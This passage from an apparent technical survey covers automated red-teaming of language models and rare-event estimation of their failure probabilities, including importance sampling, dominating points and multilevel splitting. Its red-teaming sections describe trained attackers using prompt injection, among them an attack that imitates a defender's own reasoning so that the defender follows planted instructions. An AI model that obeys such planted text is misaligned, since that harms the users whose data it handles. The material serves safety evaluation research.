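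The researchers used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the attacker and four small open-weight models as targets. All the reinforcement-learning methods had the same number of attempts. Against the Qwen target, Active Attacks found prompts in 6 of the judge's 11 hazard categories, while the sample prompts from each earlier method all fell into one category. The category count depends heavily on the judge. The example for specialized advice is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which most people wouldn't call an attack. Variety stopped increasing after about five rounds, and the extra fine-tuning added about 6% to the training time.

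In a second experiment, Yun and colleagues tested whether the attackers had found different weaknesses. They fine-tuned one copy of the target to refuse the GFlowNet attacker's prompts and another to refuse the prompts from Active Attacks, then tested each copy against the other attacker. On the Qwen target, 31.28% of prompts from Active Attacks worked against the copy trained on the GFlowNet's prompts, but only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts worked against the copy trained on those from Active Attacks. On the other three targets, the success rates were 24% to 31% for Active Attacks and at most 0.7% for the GFlowNet. The rate for Active Attacks varied greatly between the three repetitions, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points for Qwen, but the direction of the difference was the same for every target. Unlike a distance between embeddings, this test shows directly that training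 a model to refuse the GFlowNet's prompts leaves it vulnerable to many of those from Active Attacks.

Retraining the target doesn't always keep attacks varied. Tava trained attackers whose attacks became less varied despite regular updates to the target. These attackers kept their weights from round to round, whereas Active Attacks resets the attacker's weights each round. The two procedures also use different training algorithms and measures of variety, so the reset may not fully explain the different results.

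In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained an attacker against several defenders at once. The attacker used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for the particular weaknesses of each. When the researchers trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others.

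During this training, the attacker also found a strategy that was new to the researchers. It wrote text that imitated the defender's own reasoning, and the defender followed the planted instructions as if they were its own. Training against changing defenders can therefore produce attacks that nobody had listed. The goals, such as leaking private data, still came from the designers, and Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

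Of the four approaches, retraining gives the strongest reason to expect that the search will find unlisted failure modes, because it removes the reward for known failures without requiring anyone to name or measure the others. However, the target may learn too little from the refusals, in which case rewording an old attack will earn the reward again. It might also learn to refuse too much, such as every question about networks. An undiscovered failure in that area may then disappear before the attacker finds it, although the original model still has it.

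Retraining changes the model, so prompts that make the retrained model fail must be rerun on the original before they count toward its failure probability. The same applies to attacks found against other defenders. Most may carry over. When Yun and colleagues ran the final attacker's prompts on the four original targets, between 77% and 98% worked. But these prompts draw on all rounds, so the share could be lower for those from later rounds alone. If the target's answers vary between runs, each prompt needs many reruns, because one that causes a failure 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance of causing none in 30 attempts.

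## Dominating points and the mixture that covers them

Even a varied search produces only a collection of failures. To estimate the failure probability from them by importance sampling, we need a proposal distribution that samples every kind of failure often and gives no failure a huge weight. Rare-event theory provides a way to build one when the deployment distribution has a simple formula, such as the Gaussian (bell-curve) noise that engineers use to model disturbances to a vehicle.

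In a simple example, a drone faces two independent disturbances, a gust of wind x1 and a sensor error x2. Each is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The drone crashes if x1 ≥ 3 or x2 ≥ 3.5. The first condition has a probability of about 0.00135 and the second about 0.00023, so the total failure probability is about 0.00158. The failures form one connected region because the two conditions overlap where both disturbances are large.

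### The rate function and the dominating set

The probability density of the disturbances at a point x is proportional to exp(−I(x)), where

I(x) = (x1² + x2²) / 2

is the *rate function*. For a standard Gaussian, it is half the squared distance from the origin, so a higher rate means a less likely point. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, give the definition for other distributions:

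I(y) = max over s of [s·y − log E(exp(s·X))]

Here X is a random draw from the deployment distribution, E is the expected value, and s·y is the dot product of s and y. When X is a standard Gaussian, the formula reduces to half the squared distance.

The rate function matters because the most likely failure largely determines how rare failure is. If a is the failure with the lowest rate, the total failure probability is roughly exp(−I(a)), up to a factor that changes much more slowly. For the drone, a is (3, 0) and its rate is 4.5, so the approximation gives 0.011, about seven times the true probability. Doubling both thresholds, to 6 and 7, makes a crash 1.6 million times less likely, but the approximation is still only about 15 times the true probability.

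To define a *dominating point*, draw a line through a failure a, at right angles to the line from the origin to a. In higher dimensions this is a flat surface instead of a line. The far side is the half-space

H(a) = {x : a·(x − a) ≥ 0}

and a is the most likely point in it. A *dominating set* is a set of failures whose half-spaces together contain the whole failure event, with no point to spare: removing any of them would leave some failures uncovered. Its members are the dominating points.

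The half-space of (3, 0) contains every point with x1 ≥ 3. It leaves out failures such as (0, 3.5), whose half-space contains every point with x2 ≥ 3.5. Together, the two half-spaces cover the event, so the drone's single connected region has two dominating points.

The number of dominating points therefore depends on the shape of the failure event and can differ from the number of separate failure regions. Two separate regions need only one point if both lie in the same half-space. If the drone instead crashed whenever x1² + x2² ≥ 9, every point on the circle of radius 3 would be a dominating point, because each half-space would touch the circle only once.

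### Why a single shift fails

An obvious proposal for the drone is the original Gaussian re-centred on the most likely failure, (3, 0), so that about half the draws fail. For other distributions, the equivalent is *exponential tilting* (or twisting), which multiplies the density by exp(s·x) for a suitable vector s and rescales the result.

If the new centre is a, a draw x has the importance weight

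w(x) = exp(−I(a)) × exp(−a·(x − a))

The quantity a·(x − a) is the *overshoot*. It is positive for points beyond the dividing line and negative for points that fall short of it. The precision of the estimate depends on the second moment, the expected value of the squared weight over failing draws:

E[w(x)² × 1[x ∈ F]] = exp(−2I(a)) × E[exp(−2a·(x − a)) × 1[x ∈ F]]

If every failure lies in H(a), no overshoot is negative, so the last factor is at most 1 and the second moment is at most exp(−2I(a)). This is close to the best possible, because the second moment of an unbiased estimate is at least the square of the true probability, and that square is roughly exp(−2I(a)).

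Failures outside H(a) have negative overshoots, which make the exponential large. With the drone's proposal centred at (3, 0), the weight is exp(4.5 − 3x1). A draw at (3, 0) has a weight of 0.011, but a draw at (0, 3.5) has an overshoot of −9 and a weight of 90. In a run of 10,000 draws, that one draw would add 0.009 to the estimate, almost six times the true probability.

Such draws are very rare, but they dominate the second moment. Failures with x1 ≥ 3 contribute 0.000008 to it, and the remaining x2 failures contribute about 1.9. The variance of a single draw, divided by the squared true probability, is about 750,000, compared with about 630 for plain sampling. The shifted proposal therefore needs about 1,200 times as many draws as plain sampling to reach the same accuracy. Most runs of ordinary size contain none of these rare draws. Arief and colleagues prove in a similar example that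 the estimate can then be far too low while looking precise.

In 1990, Sadowsky and Bucklew gave a condition under which a single tilt is efficient, and Sadowsky (1996), in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*, extended the earlier results to a more abstract setting. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, then gave examples in which the variance under tilting falls more slowly than under plain sampling, grows as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite. In all the examples, the rare event can happen in more than one way, and Glasserman and Wang propose estimators that give explicit weight to the less likely ways.

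Dieker and Mandjes (2003), in *On Asymptotically Efficient Simulation Of Large Deviation Probabilities*, sharpened the earlier conditions. Under mild assumptions, a single tilt by the vector s is efficient exactly when

min over all x of [I(x) − s·x] + min over failures of [I(x) + s·x] = 2 × min over failures of I(x)

For a standard Gaussian shifted to its most likely failure a, s equals a. Completing the square turns the equation into the requirement that every failure lie at least 2|a| from the point −a, where |a| is the distance of a from the origin.

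For the drone, −a is (−3, 0) and the required distance is 6. The failure at (−3, 3.5) is only 3.5 away, so the condition does not hold. It would hold if the drone tolerated sensor errors up to 6. The event would still have two dominating points, but the x2 failures would be too rare to inflate the variance. Covering every dominating point is therefore sufficient for efficiency but not always necessary.

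### The mixture theorem

The remedy is a *mixture proposal* with one component for each dominating point. To make a draw, pick component i with probability α_i and sample from the Gaussian centred at a_i. The density of the proposal is

q(x) = α_1 q_1(x) + ... + α_r q_r(x)

where r is the number of dominating points and the α_i are positive and add up to 1.

This limits the weights. Since q(x) is at least α_i q_i(x) for every i, the weight is at most 1/α_i times what it would be under component i alone:

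w(x) ≤ (1/α_i) × exp(−I(a_i)) × exp(−a_i·(x − a_i))

Every failure lies in the half-space of at least one dominating point. For that point the overshoot isn't negative, so the weight is at most exp(−I(a_i))/α_i. A failure far from one component no longer gets an enormous weight, because another component samples it more often.

When the mixture gives equal shares to (3, 0) and (0, 3.5), no failure of the drone has a weight above 0.022. The table compares the three proposals. Relative variance is the variance of a single draw divided by the square of the true probability. The last column gives the number of draws needed for a relative standard error of 10%.

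| Proposal | Relative variance | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 630 | 63,000 |
| Shift to (3, 0) only | 750,000 | 75 million |
| Equal mixture of both points | at most 5.6 | at most 560 |

The general theorem concerns a series of ever rarer events. Let g(x) be a score for how badly the system does, and let failure mean g(x) ≥ γ, so that raising γ makes failure rarer. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, prove that the mixture over all dominating points is efficient under three assumptions:

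- The inputs have a Gaussian distribution.
- The score g is piecewise linear, meaning that it is made up of flat pieces.
- Failure has a positive probability at every threshold γ.

"Efficient" here means that the second moment divided by the squared probability grows no faster than a polynomial in γ. Under plain sampling, that ratio grows exponentially. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, including those built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The result extends to inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, with a separate set of dominating points for each Gaussian.

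Arief and colleagues prove a version for other light-tailed distributions, whose extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. Instead of piecewise linearity, they assume that making any disturbance more extreme never turns a failure into a success. They also assume some technical conditions on how fast the distribution can change near the most likely failure. They trace dominating points and mixtures of this type to earlier work, including Sadowsky and Bucklew's.

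The benefit grows as failure gets rarer. Bai and colleagues compared the shifted Gaussian with a proposal that samples uniformly from a box containing all the failures, using a random forest (an average of several decision trees) with two inputs and a single dominating point. The two proposals gave similar estimates, but their precision differed. As failure became rarer, the standard deviation of a single draw rose from about 2.5 to 5 times the mean for the shifted Gaussian, and from about 5 to 40 times for the uniform proposal. At the rarest setting, the uniform proposal would therefore need about 64 times as many draws for the same precision.

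The limit on the weights holds for any mixture, not just Gaussian ones. In language-model testing, each component could be an attacker trained on one kind of failure, if its probabilities are known. The efficiency theorem doesn't apply to this case, because it relies on half-spaces and a rate function, and a set of prompts has no obvious equivalent of either.

### Finding every dominating point

The theorem assumes that somebody has found the whole dominating set. Bai and colleagues find it with a sequential search:

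1. Among the failures that remain, find the one with the lowest rate and add it to the set.
2. Cut away the half-space of that point.
3. If any failures are left, go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

For the drone, the search first finds (3, 0), with a rate of 4.5, and cuts away everything with x1 ≥ 3. The remaining failures have x1 < 3 and x2 ≥ 3.5. The most likely of these is (0, 3.5), with a rate of 6.125. Cutting away everything with x2 ≥ 3.5 leaves no failures, so the search stops, having found both points.

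If the score is piecewise linear, the search always ends, because the failure event is a finite collection of convex, flat-sided pieces and each round eliminates at least one of them. The most likely remaining failure is also the most likely point in what remains of its piece, so its half-space contains that whole remainder.

Active Attacks also removes known failures between rounds, but it does so by retraining the target, which can hide undiscovered ones. A half-space cut may also remove unexamined failures, but this does no harm because the component for that half-space already limits their weights.

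Step 3 is the hard part, because it requires proving that no failure is left. For neural networks and random forests, Bai and colleagues write each round as a mixed integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable z that is either 0 or 1. Linear constraints force the unit's output to equal its input when z = 1 and 0 when z = 0. A solver can then find the most likely remaining failure or prove that none exists. The number of variables and constraints grows in proportion to the network's size, but the solving time can grow much faster.

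A trained attacker can't provide such a proof. If it finds nothing new, there may be nothing left to find, or it may have searched in the wrong places.

### The case against requiring every point

Finding all the dominating points can take too long even for a small network. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), Bai, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with two layers of 20 ReLUs. They wanted the probability that random noise on an image's 784 pixels would change the predicted digit. They stopped the sequential search after it had taken a week to find the first 100 dominating points, so the number remaining is unknown.

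They argue that many of these points are unnecessary because the usual standard of efficiency depends on variance. A draw can dominate the variance even if it is too rare to affect any run people actually carry out.

Doubling the drone's thresholds to 6 and 7, for example, lowers the total failure probability to about one in a billion and the share from x2 failures from 15% to 0.13%. If the proposal is again a single shift, now to (6, 0), its relative variance is about 6 × 10^21, compared with 10^9 for plain sampling. But 10,000 draws have less than one chance in a hundred million of including an x2 failure with x1 < 6. In practice, the estimate will be accurate despite this variance, 0.13% too low on average with a relative standard error of about 2.6%.

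Bai and colleagues therefore propose *probabilistic efficiency*, which requires an estimate to be close to the truth with high probability after a moderate number of draws. To prove it, they split the failure event into a main part, which the proposal covers well, and an omitted part. Let V be the relative variance for the main part alone, n the number of draws and h the chance that one draw lands in the omitted part. With probability at least 1 − ε, the relative error is at most

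√(V / (n(ε − nh))) + omitted share

where the omitted share is the omitted part's fraction of the total failure probability. The formula requires nh to be smaller than ε. For the doubled thresholds, V is about 6.9, so 10,000 draws give an error of at most 12% with 95% probability. The omitted share contributes only 0.13 percentage points of that. At the original thresholds, nh is about 1.2 for the same number of draws, so the bound doesn't apply.

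If there are finitely many dominating points and one is more likely than all the others, a proposal aimed at that point alone can be proved probabilistically efficient. If several points tie for most likely, the proposal should mix all of them. The less likely points account for a vanishing share of the failure probability as failures become rarer.

In the experiments, adding dominating points made little difference to the estimates. One experiment estimated the probability that a random walk reaches a given level within ten steps, a problem with ten dominating points, one for each step. For the rarest event compared, the estimate from 10,000 draws was 9.15 × 10^-8 with one point and 9.23 × 10^-8 with all ten. Using all ten also roughly doubled the width of the confidence interval, because many draws went to components that contributed almost nothing to the estimate.

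The half-space of the most likely point contained only about 85% of the failure probability in that experiment, but the estimate wasn't 15% too low because the proposal also sampled failures outside the half-space. About 0.4% of the draws were such failures. Bai and colleagues found that the omitted share was below one in ten million when they counted only failures that break the distance condition as omitted.

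The drone's x2 failures are harder to reach from (3, 0). Only about one draw in 10,000 is an x2 failure with x1 < 3, and x1 is usually between 2 and 3 in those draws, whereas most x2 failures in use have x1 near 0. The effect of omitting a dominating point therefore depends on where its failures lie as well as how probable they are.

Leaving out points can also make confidence intervals unreliable. For the digit classifier, nominal 95% intervals from a single point contained the reference value only about 88% of the time at three of the four noise levels, compared with about 94% for intervals from 100 points. At the fourth level, where failures were rarest, the single-point intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

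### Knowing that the omitted points are minor

The argument for leaving out points assumes that they contribute little, which can be false at the probabilities people want to estimate. Bai and colleagues themselves give an example in which a single disturbance causes failure when it is at least 4 or at most −4.04 in standard units. Failures on the negative side are 84% as probable as those on the positive side, but each draw from a proposal centred at 4 has a probability of only about 4 × 10^-16 of landing on the negative side's failures. A run of 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss them and give an estimate of the failure probability that is about 46% too low.

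This proposal is still efficient under the theorem, because 4 is slightly more likely than −4.04 and the result concerns ever rarer events. Scaling up both thresholds would reduce the omitted share to 1% only once the probability of failure fell below 10^-100. Bai and colleagues consider the error arguably acceptable because the estimate has the right order of magnitude, but they say it is safer to use every dominating point when finding them all is feasible. Taking more draws doesn't fix the omission, because the guarantee holds only for moderate runs. A much longer run may hit an omitted region and pick up one of the enormous weights.

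The suggested stopping rule gives the same result in both situations. The search stops when the squared distance of the next point is more than C times that of the last one, where C is any constant above 1. This ratio is 1.36 both for the drone (12.25/9) and at the doubled thresholds (49/36). With C = 1.3, the rule drops the x2 failures in both cases, although they make up 15% of all failures for the drone and 0.13% at the doubled thresholds.

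The distance of the next point puts an upper bound on the missing failure probability, because every remaining failure lies at least that far from the origin. In two dimensions, a standard Gaussian draw lands at distance d or more from the origin with probability exp(−d²/2). For the doubled thresholds, d = 7 gives a bound of about 2.3% of the total. But the bound is useless for the digit classifier, because in 784 dimensions a typical draw lies about 28 units from the origin, much farther than the most likely failures.

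Many minor dominating points can also add up. At the highest of the four noise levels, those after the tenth together accounted for about 8% of the digit classifier's failure probability. Bai and colleagues could calculate this share only because they had estimated the total separately with 10 billion plain draws. Anyone who can run the system under test that many times has little need for importance sampling to estimate a failure probability of this size.

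A black-box search, which reveals only whether each attempt fails, provides even less information. It can't show that the remaining failures are improbable, and it may not have found the most likely one. Arief and colleagues address this by learning a region that encloses the failure event and estimating an upper bound on its probability. Without a bound like this, we can only guess whether a point is unimportant enough to leave out.

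An attacker trained only on success would get the same reward for failures caused by the drone's sensor errors as for those caused by the more common gusts of wind. If it settled on sensor errors, a proposal distribution built around the failures it found would typically put the failure probability at about 0.00023, omitting 85% of the total.

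## What the estimate looks like when a mode is missing

When a proposal misses a dominating point, the estimate can be far too low and still look precise. A theorem by Arief and colleagues shows how this happens with a single disturbance and two failure modes.

### The underestimation theorem

Let X be a standard Gaussian disturbance, and suppose the system fails if X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, where γ is large and k lies between 0 and 3. The proposal is a Gaussian centred at γ with standard deviation 1, so a draw x has the weight exp(γ²/2 − γx). The theorem has two parts:

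- The second moment of the estimate, divided by the squared failure probability, grows exponentially in γ. By the usual standard, the proposal is therefore inefficient.
- If the number of draws is large compared with γ but grows no faster than a power of it, the estimate will probably be close to P(X ≥ γ), the probability of the first mode alone. The relative variance computed from the draws will probably be small too, growing at most in proportion to γ.

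Both parts follow from the same calculation. Multiplying the squared weight by the proposal's density gives

w(x)² q(x) = exp(γ²) × (density at x of a Gaussian centred at −γ)

The failures with X ≥ γ contribute a tiny amount to the second moment, exp(γ²) × P(Z ≥ 2γ), where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. Those with X ≤ −kγ contribute exp(γ²) × P(Z ≤ (1 − k)γ), which is enormous when k is below 1. But the proposal produces a failure with X ≤ −kγ with probability only P(Z ≥ (1 + k)γ), so a run of realistic length almost never includes one.

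The limit of 3 on k comes from Dieker and Mandjes's distance condition for an efficient single shift. The second mode meets this condition only when k is 3 or more.

### A worked example

If γ = 4 and the second threshold is −3, then k = 0.75. The first mode has a probability of about 0.0000317 and the second about 0.00135. The total is about 0.00138, so the second mode accounts for 98% of all failures.

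In a run of 10,000 draws from the Gaussian centred at 4, about 5,000 fail, practically always at 4 or above. The estimate settles near 0.0000317, about 44 times too low, with a reported standard error of about 2.1%. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.0000304 to 0.0000330.

A single draw from the proposal has a probability of about 1.3 in a trillion of reaching −3 or below, so about one run in 78 million contains such a draw. The more common kind of failure is about a billion times rarer under the proposal than in use.

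The output does not depend on where the second threshold lies or whether one exists. The table shows what the same typical result, 0.0000317 with a 2.1% standard error, would mean in four systems.

| Second threshold | True failure probability | Typical estimate is too low by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0000317 | 0% |
| −5 | 0.0000320 | 0.9% |
| −4 | 0.0000633 | 50% |
| −3 | 0.00138 | 98% |

The true variance doesn't distinguish the harmless omission from the serious one either. With 10,000 draws, the true standard error is about 20,000 times the failure probability when the second threshold is −3 and about 370,000 times when it is −5. This supports Bai and colleagues' objection to judging proposals by variance alone, but it doesn't help someone who has only a run's output and doesn't know which row of the table applies.

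### Unbiased and almost always too low

The estimate is still unbiased, because the proposal gives every possible value of X some probability. But its average over all possible runs depends on runs that are too rare to observe in practice.

A draw at −3 has a weight of e^20, or about 485 million, and draws further out have larger weights. One such draw in a run of 10,000 raises the estimate by at least 48,500, and by about 105,000 on average, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Only about one run in 78 million includes such a draw, and 105,000 divided by 78 million is 0.00135, the contribution missing from all the other runs. Those runs come out 44 times too low and the rare one comes out tens of millions of times too high, but together they average to the right answer.

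The reported standard error is small for the same reason. The program calculates it from the spread of the sample's weights, and an ordinary sample contains none of the huge weights. The true standard error is about 27, but almost all of it comes from the one run in 78 million.

More draws won't correct the estimate unless their number is astronomical. A hundred times as many would cut the reported standard error tenfold, to 0.2%, but leave the estimate at 0.0000317, so the user would be more confident in the same wrong number.

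The mixture from the dominating-point theorem corrects the estimate. If half the draws come from a Gaussian centred at 4 and half from one centred at −3, no failing draw has a weight above 0.022. The estimate settles near 0.00138, with a standard error of about 2.7%. The faulty proposal has a slightly smaller standard error, 2.1%, so anyone choosing between the two by reported error would pick the faulty one.

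Plain sampling would also have exposed the problem. In 10,000 draws from the original distribution, we would expect about 14 failures, nearly all at −3 or below, compared with about 0.3 if the true probability were 0.0000317.

### How many draws would be enough

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an exact condition for an importance-sampling estimate to approach the truth. The condition concerns a failure drawn from the true failure distribution, which is the deployment distribution restricted to failures. The failure's *normalized weight* is its importance weight under the proposal divided by the total failure probability. The ratio of the estimate to the truth converges to 1 if and only if this weight becomes negligible compared with the number of draws from the proposal.

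A step in their proof also explains the value that the faulty estimate settles on. Suppose we discard every draw that would by itself add more than 10% of the true probability to the estimate. The expected value of the remaining estimate, as a share of the true probability, equals the share of true failures whose normalized weight is below a tenth of the number of draws. In the worked example, failures at 4 or above have normalized weights of at most 0.24, well below this limit. All failures at −3 or below have weights above it. The expected value of the remaining estimate is therefore 2.3% of the true probability, or 0.0000317.

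The smallest normalized weight on the missed side is e^20 / 0.00138, or about 350 billion, so it would take at least that many draws before the missed side began to contribute to the estimate. Even then, we would expect only about 0.45 draws to land there. A typical failure on that side has a normalized weight of about 800 billion, and a reliable estimate would need many times that number of draws.

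| Proposal | Failures expected in 10,000 draws | Typical reported standard error | Normalized weight of a typical true failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 14 | 27% | 724 |
| Centred at 4 only | 5,000 | 2.1% | about 800 billion |
| Equal mixture | 5,000 | 2.7% | at most 16 |

The number of failures found is therefore a poor guide to the estimate's accuracy. Beh and colleagues show that the expected number of failures must grow without limit for the estimate to converge, but this isn't always enough. The proposal centred at 4 gives the wrong estimate despite finding 5,000 failures, while plain sampling gets it roughly right with only 14.

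The condition is about a series of problems, so for a single problem it is only a rule of thumb. An older rule by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis uses the average logarithm of the normalized weight and gives a similar figure, about 550 billion draws.

Neither rule can be used to check a real run, because both require knowing what true failures look like, including those the proposal misses. Numbers computed from the sample weights, such as the effective sample size, don't provide this information.

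### The cross-entropy method

In the worked example, somebody chose the wrong centre. Automatic methods for building a proposal can make the same mistake. The *cross-entropy method* fits a proposal from a chosen family, such as Gaussians, to the true failure distribution by minimizing the KL divergence between them. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, describe the standard version, which works in rounds:

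1. Draw from the current proposal and score how close each draw comes to failure.
2. Keep the draws closest to failure, known as the elite.
3. Weight the elite draws by their importance weights and fit a new proposal to them.
4. Repeat with a stricter threshold until the threshold reaches failure, then estimate the failure probability from the last proposal.

Minimizing the divergence is a sound goal. In the worked example, the single Gaussian with the smallest divergence has a mean of about −3.1, so it covers the more common mode. But the method can only estimate the divergence from its own draws. If a round starts from the Gaussian centred at 4, every failure it draws is at 4 or above, and the fitted Gaussian has a mean of about 4.23 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, which puts the other threshold 33 standard deviations from the mean.

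Arief and colleagues tested the method on a problem with two inputs and two dominating points. With a single Gaussian, it found only one of the points and gave estimates about 50% too low, though the reported relative error was below 5% at all but the rarest setting. With a mixture of two Gaussians, it performed well.

A more flexible proposal family doesn't help if no draws reach the missing mode. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) tests an improved cross-entropy method that can fit mixtures and uses all draws instead of only the elite ones. The test system fails if u1 ≥ 4 or u2 ≥ 5, where u1 and u2 are independent standard Gaussians. The first condition accounts for 99% of the total failure probability of 3.2 × 10^-5.

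The score makes this problem hard. It is the smaller of two numbers, one for each condition, and reaches zero at failure:

- The number for u1 is 0.85 − 0.1 u1 up to u1 = 3.5, and 4 − u1 beyond that.
- The number for u2 is 2.3 − u2 up to u2 = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1 u2 beyond that.

Near the origin, raising u2 therefore improves the score ten times as fast as raising u1, although u1 leads to nearly all the failures. Fewer than one in 200 of the cases with a score of 0.3 or less reached that score through u1.

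With two inputs, the cross-entropy estimates averaged 2.9 × 10^-5, close to the true failure probability. Kinnear and DiazDelaO then replaced u1 and u2 with rescaled sums of 50 inputs each, which leaves that probability unchanged. The average over 100 runs fell to 2.7 × 10^-7, which is more than 100 times too low and almost exactly the probability of the u2 failures alone. The standard deviation between runs was only 24% of that average, so repeating the procedure would have seemed to confirm the wrong estimate.

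The same thing happened in a model of two masses on springs, whose failures form two separate regions. With 100 inputs, the cross-entropy estimates averaged about a third of the true probability but varied by only 6% between runs. A method that got within about 11% of the true probability varied by 12%.

Gao and Karniadakis try to widen the search by starting with 20 mixture components, removing redundant ones as they go, and adding a heavy-tailed component that places more draws far from the centre. The heavy-tailed component's share shrinks over the rounds, so a mode that the early rounds miss becomes harder to find later.

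### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting*, also called subset simulation, doesn't need a proposal. It writes the failure probability as a product of larger ones:

P(F) = P(F_1) × P(F_2 | F_1) × ... × P(F | F_m)

Each event F_i contains all cases that score beyond some threshold, and the thresholds become stricter until they reach failure. The method starts with plain samples, keeps perhaps the 10% closest to failure, and makes small random changes to them to produce new samples beyond the same threshold. It then repeats the selection. Five levels of 10% each reach a probability of 10^-5.

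Splitting has the same weakness as cross-entropy, because early selection depends on the score. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) presents the score with u1 and u2 as a case in which the samples move away from the most likely failure. A population of 500 with scores of 0.3 or less should contain only about two samples that reached those scores through u1. If those two are lost, the later levels have no samples from which to reach 99% of the failures. With a simpler score, such as the smaller of 4 − u1 and 5 − u2, the u1 cases would be the majority at every level, although the failure event is the same.

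Luck determines whether the few important samples survive, so results differ sharply between runs. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) reports that the estimates from 100 runs on this problem cluster around two separate values. Kinnear and DiazDelaO found the same pattern with a smoothed version of splitting. Its average over 100 runs was 4.2 × 10^-5, fairly close to the true value, but the standard deviation was 2.8 times the average. As in the worked example, a reasonable average is a poor guide to a single run, but the problem is milder here, and repeating the procedure would reveal it.

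Losing a mode doesn't always distort a splitting estimate. Breitung ran the method 50 times on a problem with four equally likely failure regions, and it found all four in only nine runs. Breitung warns that missing regions could lead to systematic underestimates, but it need not in this symmetric case. The same fraction of cases passes each threshold in every region, so samples from one region can represent those from another. The estimate goes wrong when a region that looks unpromising at early thresholds holds much of the failure probability at the last one. In the two-input problem of Arief and colleagues, splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low.

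Kinnear and DiazDelaO's own method first searches for separate failure regions, then fits a mixture with one component for each starting point it found. On the problem with 100 inputs, its estimates averaged 3.1 × 10^-5, within about 4% of the true value, and it used fewer evaluations than cross-entropy. The user sets the maximum number of starting points, which was ten in the experiments. Kinnear and DiazDelaO warn that if the number of important failure regions exceeds this maximum, the method is almost certain to underestimate the failure probability.

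## Estimating rare failures in language models

Nobody can list a language model's dominating points and build a mixture around them, so researchers have adapted importance sampling, splitting and extrapolation to text. Each of these methods can leave a whole failure mode out of its estimate, but at a different step.

### Random inputs to small models

Wu and Hilton started this line of work with small models of one, two and four layers. They compared two ways of estimating how often a random input makes a given token the model's most likely output.

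One method was importance sampling over inputs. It searches for token sequences that raise the chosen token's score, using either gradients or a Markov chain that changes an input step by step, and then applies importance weights to correct for the search. The estimate omits any failure mode whose inputs the search never reaches, and it is zero if the search finds no input that produces the token.

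The other, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), extrapolates from activations, the internal vectors from which a model computes its token scores. It runs ordinary inputs and rescales their activations so that the coordinates are uncorrelated. It then splits each activation into a part pointing toward the chosen token and a remainder, and pairs every part with every remainder, so a thousand inputs give a million combinations. Some of these may be ones no real input would produce, which can make the estimate too high. But pairing can't supply a kind of input that is missing from the original sample, so the estimate leaves out the failures that kind of input would cause.

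Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than QLD, but before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, on tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate probabilities.

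Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to activations. It fits a probability distribution to the activations of ordinary inputs, draws samples from it, and repeatedly keeps those in which the chosen token is closest to being the model's top prediction. The fitted distribution has heavy tails but treats the rescaled coordinates as independent. A failure mode can be lost before splitting starts, because a smooth curve may not capture a small cluster of unusual activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to tails that the distribution fit poorly.

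Which method came out best depended on how they scored errors. An estimate of zero is infinitely wrong on a logarithmic scale, so they introduced a loss that stays finite:

loss = q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p

Here q is the true probability, p is the estimate, ε is a tiny constant, and α controls how heavily underestimates are penalized. Ignoring ε, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high when α = 1.5, and 4.8 times the penalty when α = 2. Splitting matched or beat QLD at α = 1.5, but QLD did better at α = 2 because it mostly overestimated. Concern about missed modes is a reason to prefer α = 2, but a method that overestimates the probability of familiar failures can still miss an unfamiliar one.

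### A proposal made from the model itself

Most other methods hold the prompt fixed and vary only the answer. Angell and colleagues build a proposal distribution by steering the model's activations toward harmful behaviour. This reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 at probabilities around 10^-4. They derive the steering direction from examples of the behaviour, so steering may not increase the likelihood of kinds of harm missing from those examples.

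*Iterative Unalignment*, the method of Yang and colleagues, needs no examples of failure. Its proposal is a copy of the model with slightly altered weights, which assigns a known probability to every answer it writes. Training adjusts the copy to maximize the average, over its own answers y, of

S(y) − λ R(y)

S(y) is the *surrogate*, a score that is informative even when an answer isn't a failure. R(y) sums the KL divergence between the copy's and the original's next-token probabilities over the answer's tokens. The algorithm raises λ when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, it samples new answers from the copy and reweights them to produce the estimate.

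Training needs the surrogate S(y) because a failure that occurs once in a billion answers would almost never appear for the copy to learn from. If an answer counts as a failure when it contains a certain token, S(y) can be that token's average log-probability over all positions in the answer. Training can then make the token more likely long before it first appears in an answer.

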